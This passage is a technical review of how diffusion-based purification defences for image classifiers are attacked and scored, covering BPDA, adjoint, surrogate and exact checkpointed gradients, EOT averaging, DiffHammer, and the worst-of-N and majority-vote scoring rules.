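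With more than one pixel, BPDA can get even the sign of the gradient wrong. Suppose a purifier replaces two neighbouring pixels with their average, and the classifier's gradient at the purified pair is $(1, -0.4)$. An attacker using BPDA raises the first pixel by 8 and lowers the second by 8, and the averaging cancels the change. The exact gradient at the input is $(0.3, 0.3)$, so an attacker using it raises both pixels by 8. The averaging leaves that change intact, and the loss increases.

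Under BPDA, Lee and Kim measured 81.45% accuracy for DiffPure and Du and colleagues measured 80.39%, both close to the 81.40% that Nie and colleagues had reported. The three results agree because the evaluations use the same approximation. Attacks with better gradients later reduced accuracy by about 35 points.

Lee and Kim found similar drops for other defences. Yoon's defence takes few enough steps for ordinary backpropagation, and its accuracy fell from 66.91% under BPDA to 33.48% with exact gradients. Croce and colleagues had measured 33.7% with their own attack. The accuracy of DISCO, a purifier that re-estimates the colour of each pixel, fell from 47.18% to zero.

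BPDA leaves out $\partial s_\theta/\partial u$, the denoising network's response to changes in its input. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, NeurIPS 2025) argues that this response is the weak point of the whole defence. The denoiser is itself a neural network, so an attacker with the full gradient can look for inputs on which it makes mistakes that help the attack. The usual case for purification rules this out by assuming that the denoiser always moves an image towards natural ones.

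An attack that uses the full gradient can exploit the denoiser as well as the classifier because, by the chain rule, that gradient contains the denoiser's derivatives at every step. The paper's theorem describes such an attack as changing the denoiser's parameters, which is misleading if taken literally, since the attack changes only the input and the weights stay fixed.

### Solving a second equation backwards

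Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, a standard way to differentiate through a differential equation. It is easiest to state for a purifier without randomness, whose image follows $dx/dt = f(x,t)$. Let $a(t)$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the image at time $t$. It obeys a second equation:

$$\frac{da}{dt} = -\Big(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\Big)^{\top} a$$

At $t=0$, the attacker knows the purified image and the classifier's gradient. Starting from these values, a numerical solver integrates both equations back to $t^*$. It stores only the current image $x$ and gradient $a$, so memory doesn't grow with the number of steps. For a random purifier, the solver must also reuse the noise from the forward run.

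The equation is exact for a continuous path, but a real defence takes finite steps. The solver reconstructs the earlier images instead of storing them, and the reconstructions can drift from the images the defence computed.

In the one-pixel example, the solver starts from 0.940 and takes the two steps in reverse. It arrives at 0.885 and then 0.788, but the true values were 0.792 and 0.6. It evaluates the derivatives at 0.940 and 0.885, and their product is 0.057, about a tenth of the correct 0.537. Two steps is unusually coarse, and smaller steps would reduce the error. But a real purifier has thousands of pixel values and a deep network at each step, so small errors in the path can still change the signs of the gradient.

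Lee and Kim tested the adjoint method on a deterministic version of DiffPure with ten denoising steps, few enough to compute exact gradients by ordinary backpropagation. Accuracy under PGD was 70.47% with the adjoint method and 35.96% with exact gradients, so about half of the defence's apparent robustness in the first test came from the adjoint method's inexact gradients.

The size of the error seems to depend on the set-up. Nie and colleagues also used the adjoint method to attack a deterministic version of the defence, and AutoAttack reduced that version's accuracy to 39.86%. Du and colleagues re-ran the adjoint attack on the random version and measured 88.33% accuracy, compared with 93.33% on clean images, so their attack hardly worked. They report using 100 images, although the percentages fit 60 images better.

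The adjoint method had also overstated the robustness of Kang's defence, reported as 57.76%. Lee and Kim measured 49.28% with ordinary backpropagation, about four points below the underlying network alone.

### Attacking a shorter purifier

Lee and Kim proposed a surrogate process, which removes the same total amount of noise in fewer, larger steps. The attacker backpropagates through this shorter process exactly and uses the gradient to update the perturbation. The evaluator then tests the final perturbed image on the full defence. For DiffPure, Lee and Kim raised the step size from 0.001 to 0.005, which reduced the number of denoising steps from 100 to 20.

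The surrogate's gradient is correct, but for a slightly different defence. Replacing the two steps of the one-pixel example with a single step of twice the size gives a derivative of 0.92 instead of 0.537. The attack works if perturbations that fool the short purifier also fool the long one.

Against DiffPure, PGD with the twenty-step surrogate left 46.84% accuracy, compared with 74.38% for PGD with the adjoint method. The attack weakened as the surrogate became coarser, leaving 50.12% accuracy with ten steps and 62.93% with four.

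*ADBM* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024) measured how a purifier's accuracy on clean images changes with fewer denoising steps. With the random sampler that DiffPure uses, accuracy was 90.49% with a hundred steps, 84.77% with ten and 68.75% with five. With a deterministic sampler, it was still about 92% with five steps. A very short surrogate that uses the random sampler is therefore a poor imitation of the defence under attack.

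Small mismatches between the attack and the defence matter less. Lee and Kim also used gradients from the deterministic sampler to attack a purifier that used the random one. Accuracy was 46.68%, compared with 44.77% when the attack and defence used the same sampler.

More complicated defences give the attacker more choices. Lee and Kim proposed a defence that noises and denoises an image eight times, and attacked it with six different surrogates. Robust accuracy ranged from 55.82% to 62.73%. They were right to report the lowest figure, because each is an upper estimate of the defence's true robust accuracy.

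### Recomputing instead of storing

Checkpointing gives the exact gradient without storing the intermediate activations of every step. Researchers developed it to train deep networks, and Li et al., Du et al. and Kassis et al. all used it to attack purifiers.

1. Run the purifier forwards. Save the image and the random noise at each step, and discard everything else.
2. Compute the classifier's gradient $g$ at the purified image $x_0$.
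3. Load the saved input $x_1$ of the last denoising step and run that step again, this time keeping the outputs of the network's layers.
4. Replace $g$ with $J(x_1)^{\top}g$ and discard the layer outputs.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for each earlier denoising step, then multiply by $\sqrt{\alpha}$ for the initial noising.

The result is the same product of matrices as in ordinary backpropagation. In the one-pixel example, the attacker saves the pixel values 0.6 and 0.792, computes the derivatives 0.559 and then 0.96, and multiplies them to get 0.537.

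Du and colleagues describe the memory use as constant in the number of steps, although the saved images and noise do accumulate. They take up little memory. A hundred CIFAR-10 images of 3,072 values at four bytes each take about 1.2 MB, and the saved noise takes the same amount. The attack takes longer because the attacker runs every denoising step twice.

DiffAttack, which Mintong Kang, Dawn Song and Bo Li developed, also saves intermediate images and recomputes the purification in segments. It adds a second term to the attack's loss:

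$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{CE}} + \operatorname*{mean}_{t}\,\big\|\hat{x}(t)-x(t)\big\|^2$$

up to scaling. $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual cross-entropy loss, $x(t)$ is an image on the way from the input to noise, and $\hat x(t)$ is the image at the same noise level on the way back. Increasing the distance between them pushes the purifier away from reconstructing its input. The extra term also gives the attack a signal at every noise level, so the gradient doesn't have to travel all the way back from the classifier.

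Recomputing in segments can give an exact gradient, but Du and colleagues say DiffAttack's code doesn't compute one. By their reading, it approximates the chain rule for one kind of diffusion model and still uses the adjoint method for DiffPure. DiffAttack reported 46.88% robust accuracy for DiffPure, but Du and colleagues measured 55.49% when they ran the code and purified each final image afresh. They suspect that the original procedure counted some attacks as successful because of lucky random draws.

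DiffAttack's added loss seems unnecessary once the gradient is correct. Kassis and colleagues rebuilt DiffAttack with exact gradients and compared it with a plain attack. Under majority vote, both attacks reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 39.45% on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, with a transformer classifier, accuracy was 42.21% under DiffAttack and 32.81% under the plain attack. The extra loss can therefore steer the optimisation away from producing a wrong label.

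### DiffPure under each kind of gradient

The table compares results for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255. For every result, the evaluator purified each finished adversarial image once and checked the label. "Runs" is the number of random purifications the attack averaged over for each gradient.

| Gradient | Evaluation | WideResNet classifier | Attack | Robust accuracy |
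|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPDA | Lee and Kim | 28-10 | 100 iterations, 20 runs | 81.45% |
| Adjoint | Lee and Kim | 28-10 | PGD, 200 iterations, 20 runs | 74.38% |
| Adjoint | Nie and colleagues | 28-10 | AutoAttack | 70.64% |
| Surrogate, 20 steps | Lee and Kim | 70-16 | PGD, 200 iterations, 20 runs | 51.13% |
| Surrogate, 20 steps | Lee and Kim | 28-10 | PGD, 200 iterations, 20 runs | 46.84% |
| Exact | Kassis and colleagues | 28-10 | AutoAttack, 10 iterations, 128 runs | 48.05% |
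| Exact | Li and colleagues | probably 70-16 | PGD, 200 iterations, 20 runs | 45.83% |
| Exact | Du and colleagues | 28-10 | Self-tuning PGD, 100 iterations, 20 runs | 45.69% |
| Exact | Du and colleagues | 28-10 | PGD, 100 iterations, 20 runs | 43.53% |

Du and colleagues emphasise slightly lower results, 42.75% for self-tuning PGD and 41.76% for PGD. These come from combining fifty purified copies of each image, so they are not directly comparable with the rest of the table.

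Li and colleagues compare their 45.83% with 51.13%, which they describe as the result of recent best practice. Lee and Kim published that number for a surrogate attack on the larger WideResNet-70-16, and Li and colleagues did not rerun the attack. The comparison is fair only if Li and colleagues attacked the larger network too. Their exact gradients improved on the surrogate result for the smaller network by only one point.

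Exact gradients also help to test whether randomness protects the classifier, as Nie and colleagues had concluded. Using them, Li and colleagues measured 45.83% for the random sampler and 41.21% for the deterministic one. Randomness may still help a little, but most of the 31-point advantage measured in 2022 disappeared with the better attack.

### Are exact gradients essential?

Du and colleagues conclude that reliable evaluation of defences like these requires exact gradients. The evidence against the adjoint method and BPDA is strong. In Lee and Kim's tests, switching from the adjoint method to the surrogate lowered DiffPure's accuracy by 27.5 points with the same number of PGD iterations and random runs, a drop too large to be explained by chance.

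Moving from a good surrogate to the exact gradient brings a much smaller and less certain further gain. On the deterministic version of DiffPure, Lee and Kim measured nearly the same robust accuracy with a four-step surrogate (36.41%) as with exact gradients (35.96%). But that surrogate replaced only ten steps, so the result may not carry over to a purifier with a hundred random steps.

Kassis and colleagues compared the two gradients on the random version, using majority votes over ten copies. The attack with surrogate gradients left 43.75% of images correctly classified, and the attack with exact gradients left 39.45%. They say this proves the advantage of exact gradients "unequivocally", but the difference is 11 of 256 images.

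In their other comparison, each attack's final images were purified only once, and they give 48.28% for the surrogate and 48.05% for their own exact attack. The 48.28% is Lee and Kim's average of 46.84% plus its standard deviation of 1.44 points. Compared with the average, the exact attack did slightly worse, although it ran for only 10 iterations and the surrogate ran for 200.

Du and colleagues report the largest gain on CIFAR-10. They re-ran the surrogate attack on the same 510 images and measured 50.39% accuracy, about seven points higher than the 43.53% under their own attack. With fifty copies per image, the gap was about nine points. Sampling error is unlikely to explain a gap that large, but the two tests apparently scored different purifiers. Clean accuracy was 80.00% in the surrogate test and 88.82% in the other, and an attack can't affect accuracy on clean images. Du and colleagues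 attribute the lower clean accuracy to the surrogate's denoising steps, which suggests that they scored the shortened purifier instead of the full defence.

For DiffPure on CIFAR-10, exact gradients therefore probably make the attack a few points stronger than a twenty-step surrogate does. A test on about 500 images has a standard error of roughly two points, so a single evaluation could easily miss this gain.

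The gain from exact gradients may be larger on ImageNet. ImageNet images are larger, and Lee and Kim had memory for at most ten denoising steps in their experiments with surrogate length, while DiffPure uses about 150. Their surrogate attack reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy with a ResNet-50 classifier to 38.71%, only slightly below the 40.93% they reported for the adjoint method. Du and colleagues measured 24% with exact gradients, but they used only 100 images and ran 50 iterations instead of 20, so the gradient may not explain the whole difference. Still, a surrogate with so few steps is probably too coarse, as the four-step one was on CIFAR-10.

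### Faults that corrupt an exact gradient

Checkpointing gives the exact gradient only if the second run of each step repeats the first. Kassis and colleagues examined earlier code and found several places where the two runs differed. They wrote a replacement called DiffGrad and measured how much each fault changed the gradient. Most of these measurements used one CIFAR-10 image, so they show that a fault can be serious but not how often it is.

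Rounding can also make the computed gradient wrong. torchsde, the usual library for stochastic differential equations, converts the starting time into its own number format before counting down through the steps. Checkpointing code that counts in ordinary floating-point numbers reaches slightly different times when it re-runs the denoiser. Kassis and colleagues found that this discrepancy builds up. The gradient error was more than 90% of the size of the correct gradient by $t^*=0.03$, and about 100% at DiffPure's usual $t^*=0.1$.

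They interpret the 100% error to mean that the faulty gradient was nearly at right angles to the correct one. It could also mean that the faulty gradient was close to zero, since the difference between the two would then be about as large as the correct gradient. In either case, the attack on that image would fail.

The second run can also differ from the first if it draws new random noise, because it then computes a different next image. This has little effect in plain DiffPure, because the noise drops out of each step's derivative and the code evaluates that derivative at the saved image. It matters for purifiers whose later calculations depend on the noise. DiffGrad records the random draws and replays them.

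Even with the same noise, the GPU software may use different methods for the same calculation. This changed the gradient by less than 0.01%, and forcing the software to use the same method each time eliminated the difference.

DiffHammer, a 2024 attack, had a bug in its version of the surrogate. Its code ran the purifier forwards in small steps and saved the resulting images, but in the backward pass it calculated derivatives for larger steps, which the purifier had never taken. With the settings in DiffHammer's code, the error in the gradient was about as large as the correct gradient.

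Faults like these may explain why exact gradients haven't always produced strong attacks. Liu and colleagues also used checkpointing and measured 62.11% for DiffPure, 14 points higher than Kassis and colleagues measured with the same kind of scoring. But Li and colleagues had already measured 45.83% with checkpointed gradients in 2024, so their code can't have been badly wrong, and Kassis and colleagues overstate their case when they claim to have found problems in all previous implementations.

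An evaluator can catch most of these faults with simple tests. Kassis and colleagues required every recomputed image to match the one from the forward run exactly. Du and colleagues compared the checkpointed gradient with the exact one, and the two agreed to between six and seven decimal places. Shortening the purifier to a few steps leaves enough memory for this comparison.

### Guidance and MimicDiffusion

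Matching images don't reveal a missing path from the input to the output. In a guided purifier, the input enters the calculation again at every denoising step. GDMP, a guided purifier from 2022, compares each partly denoised image with the input and moves it closer, so that the picture keeps its content. Each step subtracts a multiple of

$$\nabla_{x_t}\,d(x_t, x)$$

where $d$ measures the distance between the current image $x_t$ and the input $x$, to which GDMP first adds a matching amount of noise. The gradient of the loss with respect to $x$ now has two parts, one through the chain of denoised images and one directly through the guidance:

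$$\nabla_x L = \Big(\frac{\partial x_T}{\partial x}\Big)^{\top} g_T + \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\frac{\partial x_{t-1}}{\partial x}\Big)^{\top} g_{t-1}$$

Here $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss at $x_t$, and each derivative in the sum holds $x_t$ fixed. Basic checkpointing code computes only the first part. The second part takes extra work because the guidance is itself a gradient, which the attack must differentiate. Standard software doesn't keep the information needed to do this unless the programmer requests it.

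An attack on GDMP can still work without guidance gradients. With GDMP's usual settings, Kassis and colleagues found that leaving them out caused an error more than ten thousand times as large as the correct gradient, and they call the resulting gradient essentially meaningless. They also say that no earlier attack included guidance gradients, yet Lee and Kim's surrogate attack had reduced GDMP's accuracy to 24.06%. With guidance gradients, Kassis and colleagues measured an accuracy of 19.53%.

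The choice of gradient can also change which design looks best. Lee and Kim tested GDMP without guidance and with guidance by either mean squared error or structural similarity, a measure of how alike two images look.

| Guidance | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under BPDA | Accuracy under surrogate attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.70% | 75.23% | 38.44% |
| Mean squared error | 89.96% | 75.59% | 24.06% |
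| Structural similarity | 93.75% | 74.02% | 6.88% |

Guidance improves clean accuracy, but the surrogate attack shows that it removes most of the robustness. BPDA detects almost none of this loss. The loss makes sense because guidance that pulls the image back towards the input also restores some of the attacker's perturbation.

MimicDiffusion starts from pure noise and uses the input only to guide the denoising. No chain of images connects the input to the output, so gradients can reach the input only through the guidance. If the software drops those gradients, the attack has no useful direction to follow.

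The original evaluation of MimicDiffusion reported robust accuracies of 92.67% and 92.26% on CIFAR-10 with two different classifiers. Kassis and colleagues restored the guidance gradients and ran AutoAttack again. Accuracy fell to 2.73% and 4.30% when they counted an image as misclassified if the classifier got any of its 128 purified copies wrong. This much stricter scoring rule explains part of the drop. But under a majority vote over the 128 copies, which is far more lenient, accuracy was still only 25.78% and 27.73%, so the missing gradients accounted for most of the apparent robustness.

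### When the exact gradient carries no information

Du and colleagues report their most dramatic result for an energy-based model. This kind of generative model assigns a number, the energy $U(x)$, to every image, with lower energies for more natural ones. The defence purifies an image by taking 1,500 small steps towards lower energy, with random noise added each time:

$$x^{(k+1)} = x^{(k)} - \frac{\eta^2}{2}\nabla U\big(x^{(k)}\big) + \eta z_k$$

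The original evaluation used BPDA and reported 54.9% robust accuracy. The checkpointed attack reduced accuracy to 6.08%, but Du and colleagues had retrained the energy model before attacking it.

They did this because of the model's activation function, the simple non-linear function applied after each layer. Each step of the defence already contains the gradient of $U$, so backpropagation needs its second derivatives:

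$$J = I - \frac{\eta^2}{2}\nabla^2 U$$

The original model used leaky ReLU, which is two straight lines joined at zero. Its second derivative is zero except at the join, so $\nabla^2 U$ is also zero except where a unit is at its join. Every $J$ is then the identity matrix, and the exact gradient through all 1,500 steps equals the BPDA gradient. This is a case of shattered gradients, in which backpropagation is correct but gives the attacker no information about how the purifier responds.

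Du and colleagues retrained the defence with a smooth activation function, which has useful second derivatives. The two models seem similar otherwise. Clean accuracy was 84.12% for the original and 84.51% for the retrained version. In new tests with BPDA, the original kept 53.50% accuracy and the retrained version 49.80%.

The fairest comparison is therefore on the retrained model, where accuracy fell from 49.80% with BPDA to 6.08% with exact gradients. This is strong evidence that evaluations with BPDA had overestimated the robustness of this type of defence. It doesn't show that the original model's accuracy is also 6.08%. Du and colleagues leave defences with non-smooth activations to future work. An attacker could try perturbations computed on the retrained model against the original, or run the original forwards and use the smooth activation only in the backward pass.

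DiffPure doesn't have this problem, because its denoising network uses a smooth activation function and each step needs only first derivatives.

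## How should a defence that answers at random be attacked and scored?

DiffPure draws new noise every time it runs, so even an exact gradient describes only one possible run, and the predicted label can change between runs. An evaluator therefore has to decide which gradient the attack should follow and how many wrong answers count as a successful attack on an image. Either choice can change DiffPure's measured accuracy by more than ten percentage points.

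### How averaging steadies the gradient

EOT averages the gradients from $N$ independent runs. The variance of this average, $\bar g_N$, falls as $N$ grows:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar g_N) = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(g_i)}{N}$$

Here $g_i$ is the gradient through the $i$-th random purification, and the variance is that of the gradient with respect to a single pixel value. Averaging leaves the expected gradient unchanged and shrinks the typical error by a factor of $\sqrt N$, so halving the error takes four times as many purifications.

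PGD with an $\ell_\infty$ limit is sensitive to this error because it moves every pixel value by a full step, however uncertain the sign of its gradient is. Suppose the gradient for one pixel value is roughly normally distributed over all possible runs, with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1. The table shows the chance that PGD moves the value in the right direction, and the average progress in that direction as a share of a full step.

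| Runs averaged | Chance of the right direction | Average progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 16% |
| 10 | 74% | 47% |
| 20 | 81% | 63% |
| 128 | 99% | 98% |

A longer attack can partly make up for noisy gradients, because each iteration draws new noise and the errors tend to cancel. But if the evaluator stops early, an attack that failed because of noise looks the same as one that failed because the defence is robust.

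In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured how the number of runs per gradient affects robust accuracy on the first 1,024 CIFAR-10 test images. With 20 iterations of PGD, increasing the runs per gradient from one to ten lowered DiffPure's robust accuracy from 69.04% to 55.96% and GDMP's from 53.13% to 40.97%. Two simpler versions of DiffPure also lost 12 to 13 points. With 200 iterations and 20 runs per gradient, DiffPure's accuracy fell to 48.93%.

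Earlier evaluators averaged over few runs partly because of their software. Kassis and colleagues point out that standard attack packages purify the copies one after another. Their own code purifies them in parallel, which let them average over up to 128 runs on CIFAR-10.

### When the average misleads

Even an accurate average of the gradients over random purifications can point the attack in the wrong direction. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) argues that different purifications of the same image often fail under different perturbations, so their gradients conflict. The paper calls this the gradient dilemma.

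Suppose the attacker controls a single number $r$ between −8 and 8. In half of all purifications the loss is $-(r-8)^2$, and in the other half it is $-(r+8)^2$. The average loss is $-(r^2+64)$, which is highest at $r=0$. EOT maximises this average, so it leaves the image unchanged, although $r=8$ would give the highest possible loss in half of the purifications. Wang and colleagues prove more generally that if the best perturbations for two groups of purifications are far enough apart, maximising the average loss does worse than attacking one group and ignoring the other.

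DiffHammer looks for the largest group of purifications that a single perturbation can fool. Each iteration has four steps.

1. The attack purifies the current image ten times and computes the classifier's loss and gradient at each purified copy.
2. It estimates which small change would fool as many of the ten as possible, and gives each purification a weight according to how likely that change is to fool it.
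3. It adds up the weighted gradients and passes the sum back through one representative purification, instead of passing each gradient back through its own.
4. It blends the result with the gradient from the previous iteration and takes an ordinary attack step.

The shortcut in step 3 weakens the attack only slightly. When Wang and colleagues passed every gradient through its own purification, DiffPure's accuracy fell by another 3.5 points, but the calculation took about ten times as long. When they left out the purifier's gradient, as BPDA does, accuracy rose by 27 points. Doubling the number of purifications per iteration to twenty made the attack only 1.4 points stronger.

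DiffPure's classifier labelled 52.73% of the purified copies correctly under PGD with EOT and 42.54% under DiffHammer, which came close to that result within about 20 iterations. DiffHammer improved on PGD by less than two points against a third purifier, which adjusts the image until it scores as more natural under the diffusion model, so the gradient dilemma is more severe for some purifiers than for others. A faulty gradient calculation in DiffHammer's code may have weakened the PGD attack in the comparison.

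### Does the protection come from purification or from randomness?

If different noise draws need different perturbations, DiffPure may be robust mainly because the attacker cannot predict the noise. Liu and colleagues tested this in what they call the deterministic white-box setting, where the attacker is given the exact random numbers the defence will use.

One study compared two simpler versions of DiffPure. One adds random noise at the start and at every denoising step, while the other adds noise only at the start and then denoises deterministically. When the attacker knew only the starting noise, the version with deterministic denoising lost almost all its robustness, while the fully random version kept much of it but lost most when the attacker knew all the noise.

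This helps explain why Li and colleagues found a difference of less than five points between random and deterministic denoising. The deterministic denoiser still receives a randomly noised image, and Liu and colleagues' experiment suggests that this one random draw provides most of the protection.

Liu and colleagues conclude that diffusion purifiers mainly use randomness to avoid the most damaging perturbations and are weak at removing them. The evidence supports this for any fixed set of random numbers, because the purifier and classifier together are then about as easy to attack as an undefended network. An adversarially trained network keeps much of its accuracy under attack without using randomness. But a normal white-box attacker doesn't know the random numbers in advance, so the results don't mean that DiffPure's true robust accuracy is near zero. They would apply directly if an attacker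 could predict the defender's random numbers.

Randomness can raise a defence's measured accuracy in two ways. It makes gradients noisy, which an attacker can overcome by averaging more runs. It can also mean that no single perturbation works against most of the noise draws, which is real protection because more computation does not overcome it. Liu and colleagues recommend increasing the variance of the gradients to gain both effects, and in a preliminary test, extra random steps improved robustness but slightly reduced clean accuracy. Evaluating such a defence requires more runs per gradient than evaluating plain DiffPure, because otherwise the gradient noise will inflate the measured robustness.

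They also tried to improve the purification. Their training method perturbs images to mislead a classifier, reshapes the perturbations to resemble Gaussian noise, and trains the diffusion model to remove them. With this training, DiffPure's robust accuracy rose from 55.96% to 62.11% under the short attack and from 48.93% to 55.76% under the long one. The simpler purifiers also became more robust to an attacker who knew the random numbers, so better noise removal probably explains at least some of the improvement.

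Kassis and colleagues compared that 62.11% with their own 48.05%, but their figure is for plain DiffPure. Liu and colleagues' result for plain DiffPure under the long attack is almost the same, at 48.93%, so the gap is not evidence that Liu and colleagues computed their gradients incorrectly.

### Why AutoAttack does worse than plain PGD

Lee and Kim found that PGD was a stronger attack than AutoAttack against purifiers, although the reverse would normally be expected. DiffPure kept 46.84% accuracy under PGD with EOT and 63.60% under AutoAttack, and the gap for Yoon's defence was larger, at 26 points. With an $\ell_2$ limit of 0.5, the differences were smaller but in the same direction, and DiffPure kept 79.45% under PGD with EOT and 81.70% under AutoAttack.

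AutoAttack's version for randomised defences keeps only the two self-tuning PGD attacks and averages each gradient over 20 runs. The averaging helps the attack find a direction, but Liu, Liu and colleagues say in *AutoAttackFix* that AutoAttack still checks whether the attack has succeeded with a single run of the defence.

An image that the defence gets wrong in one purification out of ten can look like a successful adversarial example after one unlucky purification. AutoAttack then stops attacking that image, but when the evaluator purifies it again, the classifier will probably be right. This can happen before the attack begins, because DiffPure misclassifies about a tenth of clean images on any given run and AutoAttack returns those images unperturbed.

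Liu and colleagues proposed a change to AutoAttack's code that tests each candidate image 20 times and keeps the one with the lowest accuracy. They report that it raises the attack's success rate by up to ten percentage points on diffusion purifiers. This is less than the 17-point gap that Lee and Kim found for DiffPure, so the change may not account for the whole gap. An evaluator who uses AutoAttack on a randomised defence should check whether the installed copy includes this change. They should also compute the final score on fresh purifications, because the chosen candidate's low accuracy over 20 runs was probably partly due to chance.

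Yeh, Yu and Lu (2025), in *Test-Time Adversarial Defense with Opposite Adversarial Path and High Attack Time Cost*, blame the gradients instead. Nie and colleagues' code called the adjoint method once for the whole denoising process. Yeh and colleagues called it separately for each of the hundred steps, which gave them the intermediate images and presumably stopped reconstruction errors from building up. Under the version of AutoAttack for randomised defences, DiffPure's accuracy fell from 76.56% to 64.06%.

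That is a difference of eight images in a test of only 64, but accuracy also fell on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Coarse gradients may therefore explain part of the high accuracy measured in 2022. They can't explain why PGD beat AutoAttack in Lee and Kim's comparison, because both attacks used gradients from the same shortened purifier.

AutoAttack's test for success seems to cause more of the problem than its self-tuning step size. The step size could also be a weakness, since AutoAttack adjusts it according to whether a noisy loss has improved. But with exact gradients, Du and colleagues found a difference of only about two points between self-tuning and plain PGD. For self-tuning PGD, they used the perturbed image with the highest loss and didn't stop at the first wrong label.

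### Four scoring rules

After the attack has produced its images, the evaluator has to combine the defence's random answers into one number. Let $S$ be the number of images and $N$ the number of times the defence purifies each one. Let $A_{ij}$ be 1 if the classifier gets the $i$-th purified copy of image $j$ wrong, and 0 if right.

The single-purification score uses one copy of each image:

$$R_{\text{single}} = 1-\frac{1}{S}\sum_{j=1}^{S} A_{1j}$$

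The average score is the share of all purified copies that the classifier labels correctly:

$$R_{\text{avg}} = 1-\frac{1}{NS}\sum_{j=1}^{S}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A_{ij}$$

The worst-of-$N$ score counts an image as lost if any of its copies fails:

$$R_{\text{worst}} = 1-\frac{1}{S}\sum_{j=1}^{S} \max_{i} A_{ij}$$

The majority-vote score counts an image as lost if $V_j$, the most common label among its $N$ copies, differs from the true label $y_j$:

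$$R_{\text{vote}} = 1-\frac{1}{S}\sum_{j=1}^{S} \mathbf{1}\big[V_j \ne y_j\big]$$

Du and colleagues average the classifier's outputs over the copies and choose the class with the highest average. This is much like a majority vote, except that copies on which the classifier is more confident have more influence.

The table gives the chance that each of two hypothetical perturbed images counts as lost. The classifier gets the first image wrong in 10% of purifications and the second in 60%. The example assumes that the wrong label is always the same and that a tied vote goes to the correct label.

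| Rule | Fails in 10% of purifications | Fails in 60% of purifications |
|---|---|---|
| One purification | 10% | 60% |
| Any failure among ten | 65% | 99.99% |
| Majority of ten | 0.01% | 63% |
| Majority of fifty | practically 0% | 90% |

For the first image, the chance of at least one failure in ten is $1-0.9^{10}=0.65$. It loses the vote only if it fails at least six times out of ten. The table omits the average score because that score doesn't count each image as either lost or saved. It deducts a tenth of the first image and six tenths of the second, the same as the single-purification score does on average.

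As the number of votes grows, the correct label becomes almost certain to win if the image is misclassified less than half the time. If it is misclassified more than half the time, the correct label becomes almost certain to lose when the errors all give the same wrong label, but it can still win when they are split among several. For example, an image that receives the correct label 40% of the time and each of two wrong labels 30% of the time would usually be classified correctly by the vote.

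### The case for counting any failure

Wang and colleagues purify each image ten times and report the worst-of-ten score alongside the average. They object to single-purification scores because an attacker can submit the same image again, and one success may be enough to get past a login system.

In their tests, 46.3% of DiffPure's images under attack failed in some of the ten purifications but not in all. They estimate that a single purification overstates DiffPure's robustness to ten attempts by 17.9 points. They also prove that an unbiased estimate of robustness to $M$ attempts needs at least $M$ purifications per image. If an image fails $k$ times in $N$ purifications, the unbiased estimate of its chance of surviving $M$ attempts is

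$$\binom{N-k}{M}\Big/\binom{N}{M}$$

The estimated chance of surviving $M$ attempts is the share of all possible selections of $M$ purifications that contain no failure. With five failures in fifty purifications, the estimated chance of surviving ten attempts is 31%. Fifty purifications per image are enough to estimate the score for any number of attempts up to fifty.

The average score alone can't tell us how many images a defence labels correctly on every attempt. DiffPure's purified copies of clean CIFAR-10 images received the correct label 90.98% of the time. If every image failed equally often, only 39% of them would be labelled correctly in all ten of ten attempts. Wang and colleagues measured 76.56%, because the failures come mostly from a minority of images.

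That 76.56% is also the proper baseline for a worst-of-ten score under attack, because almost a quarter of the unmodified images are misclassified at least once in ten attempts. Under DiffHammer the worst-of-ten score was 22.66%, so the attack accounts for 54 points of the shortfall from 100% and ordinary mistakes for the other 23. Ordinary mistakes lower the worst-of-ten score much less when the classification task is easy. On a set of ten easily recognised ImageNet classes, DiffPure's clean accuracy was 97.03% on average and 95.31% when scored by the worst of ten attempts.

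Wang and colleagues also put DiffPure in front of an adversarially trained network whose robust accuracy alone was 60.0%. Across their attacks, the combination's lowest average robust accuracy was 51.75%, and its lowest worst-of-ten robust accuracy was 35.15%. Adding the purifier therefore made this network less robust to a single attempt, and much less robust when the attacker could retry.

Kassis and colleagues argue that even ten attempts may be too few. A login system can lock an account, but a spammer can keep sending variants to a filter that doesn't remember earlier messages. They call the single-purification score statistically invalid and propose running the defence with majority voting instead. Their results below use 256 CIFAR-10 images, a WideResNet-70-16 classifier and ten purifications per vote. All the attacks except BPDA use exact gradients.

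| Attack | DiffPure, any failure | DiffPure, majority | GDMP, any failure | GDMP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPDA | 32.81% | 72.27% | 27.73% | 53.52% |
| AutoAttack | 17.19% | 39.45% | 7.03% | 16.8% |
| DiffAttack | 15.63% | 39.45% | 3.91% | 14.45% |
| DiffHammer | 10.16% | 38.28% | 7.81% | 25.39% |

The scoring rule affects which attack looks best. On DiffPure, DiffHammer beats AutoAttack by 18 images when any failure counts, but by only three under majority vote. On GDMP, the two attacks are about equal when any failure counts, and DiffHammer is clearly worse under majority vote. Kassis and colleagues attribute the differences in the "any failure" scores to chance, although 18 images out of 256 is a large gap for chance to explain.

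DiffHammer's design offers another explanation. If the attack concentrates on a group containing 40% of the purifications and fools all of them, the defence will almost certainly misclassify the image at least once in ten attempts, but a majority vote will still usually classify it correctly. An attack on a majority-vote defence has to fool more than half of the purifications, and the larger group may not contain that many.

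Wang and colleagues' own PGD attack left DiffPure with a worst-of-ten score of 31.05%, about 14 points above the AutoAttack result in the table. Kassis and colleagues report the worst-of-ten score as 36.91%, apparently because they swapped the results for DiffPure and GDMP.

### The case against stopping at the first failure

Although Kassis and colleagues describe their strictest score as worst-of-ten, it allows far more than ten draws. They test ten purifications at every attack step and stop as soon as one fails, so an attack of 100 steps can include 1,000 draws. If an image fails in 1% of purifications and the attack never raises that rate, the chance that at least one of those draws fails is $1-0.99^{1000}$, or more than 99.99%. BPDA's results are consistent with this problem, since it looks strong when any failure counts but leaves 72.27% accuracy under majority vote.

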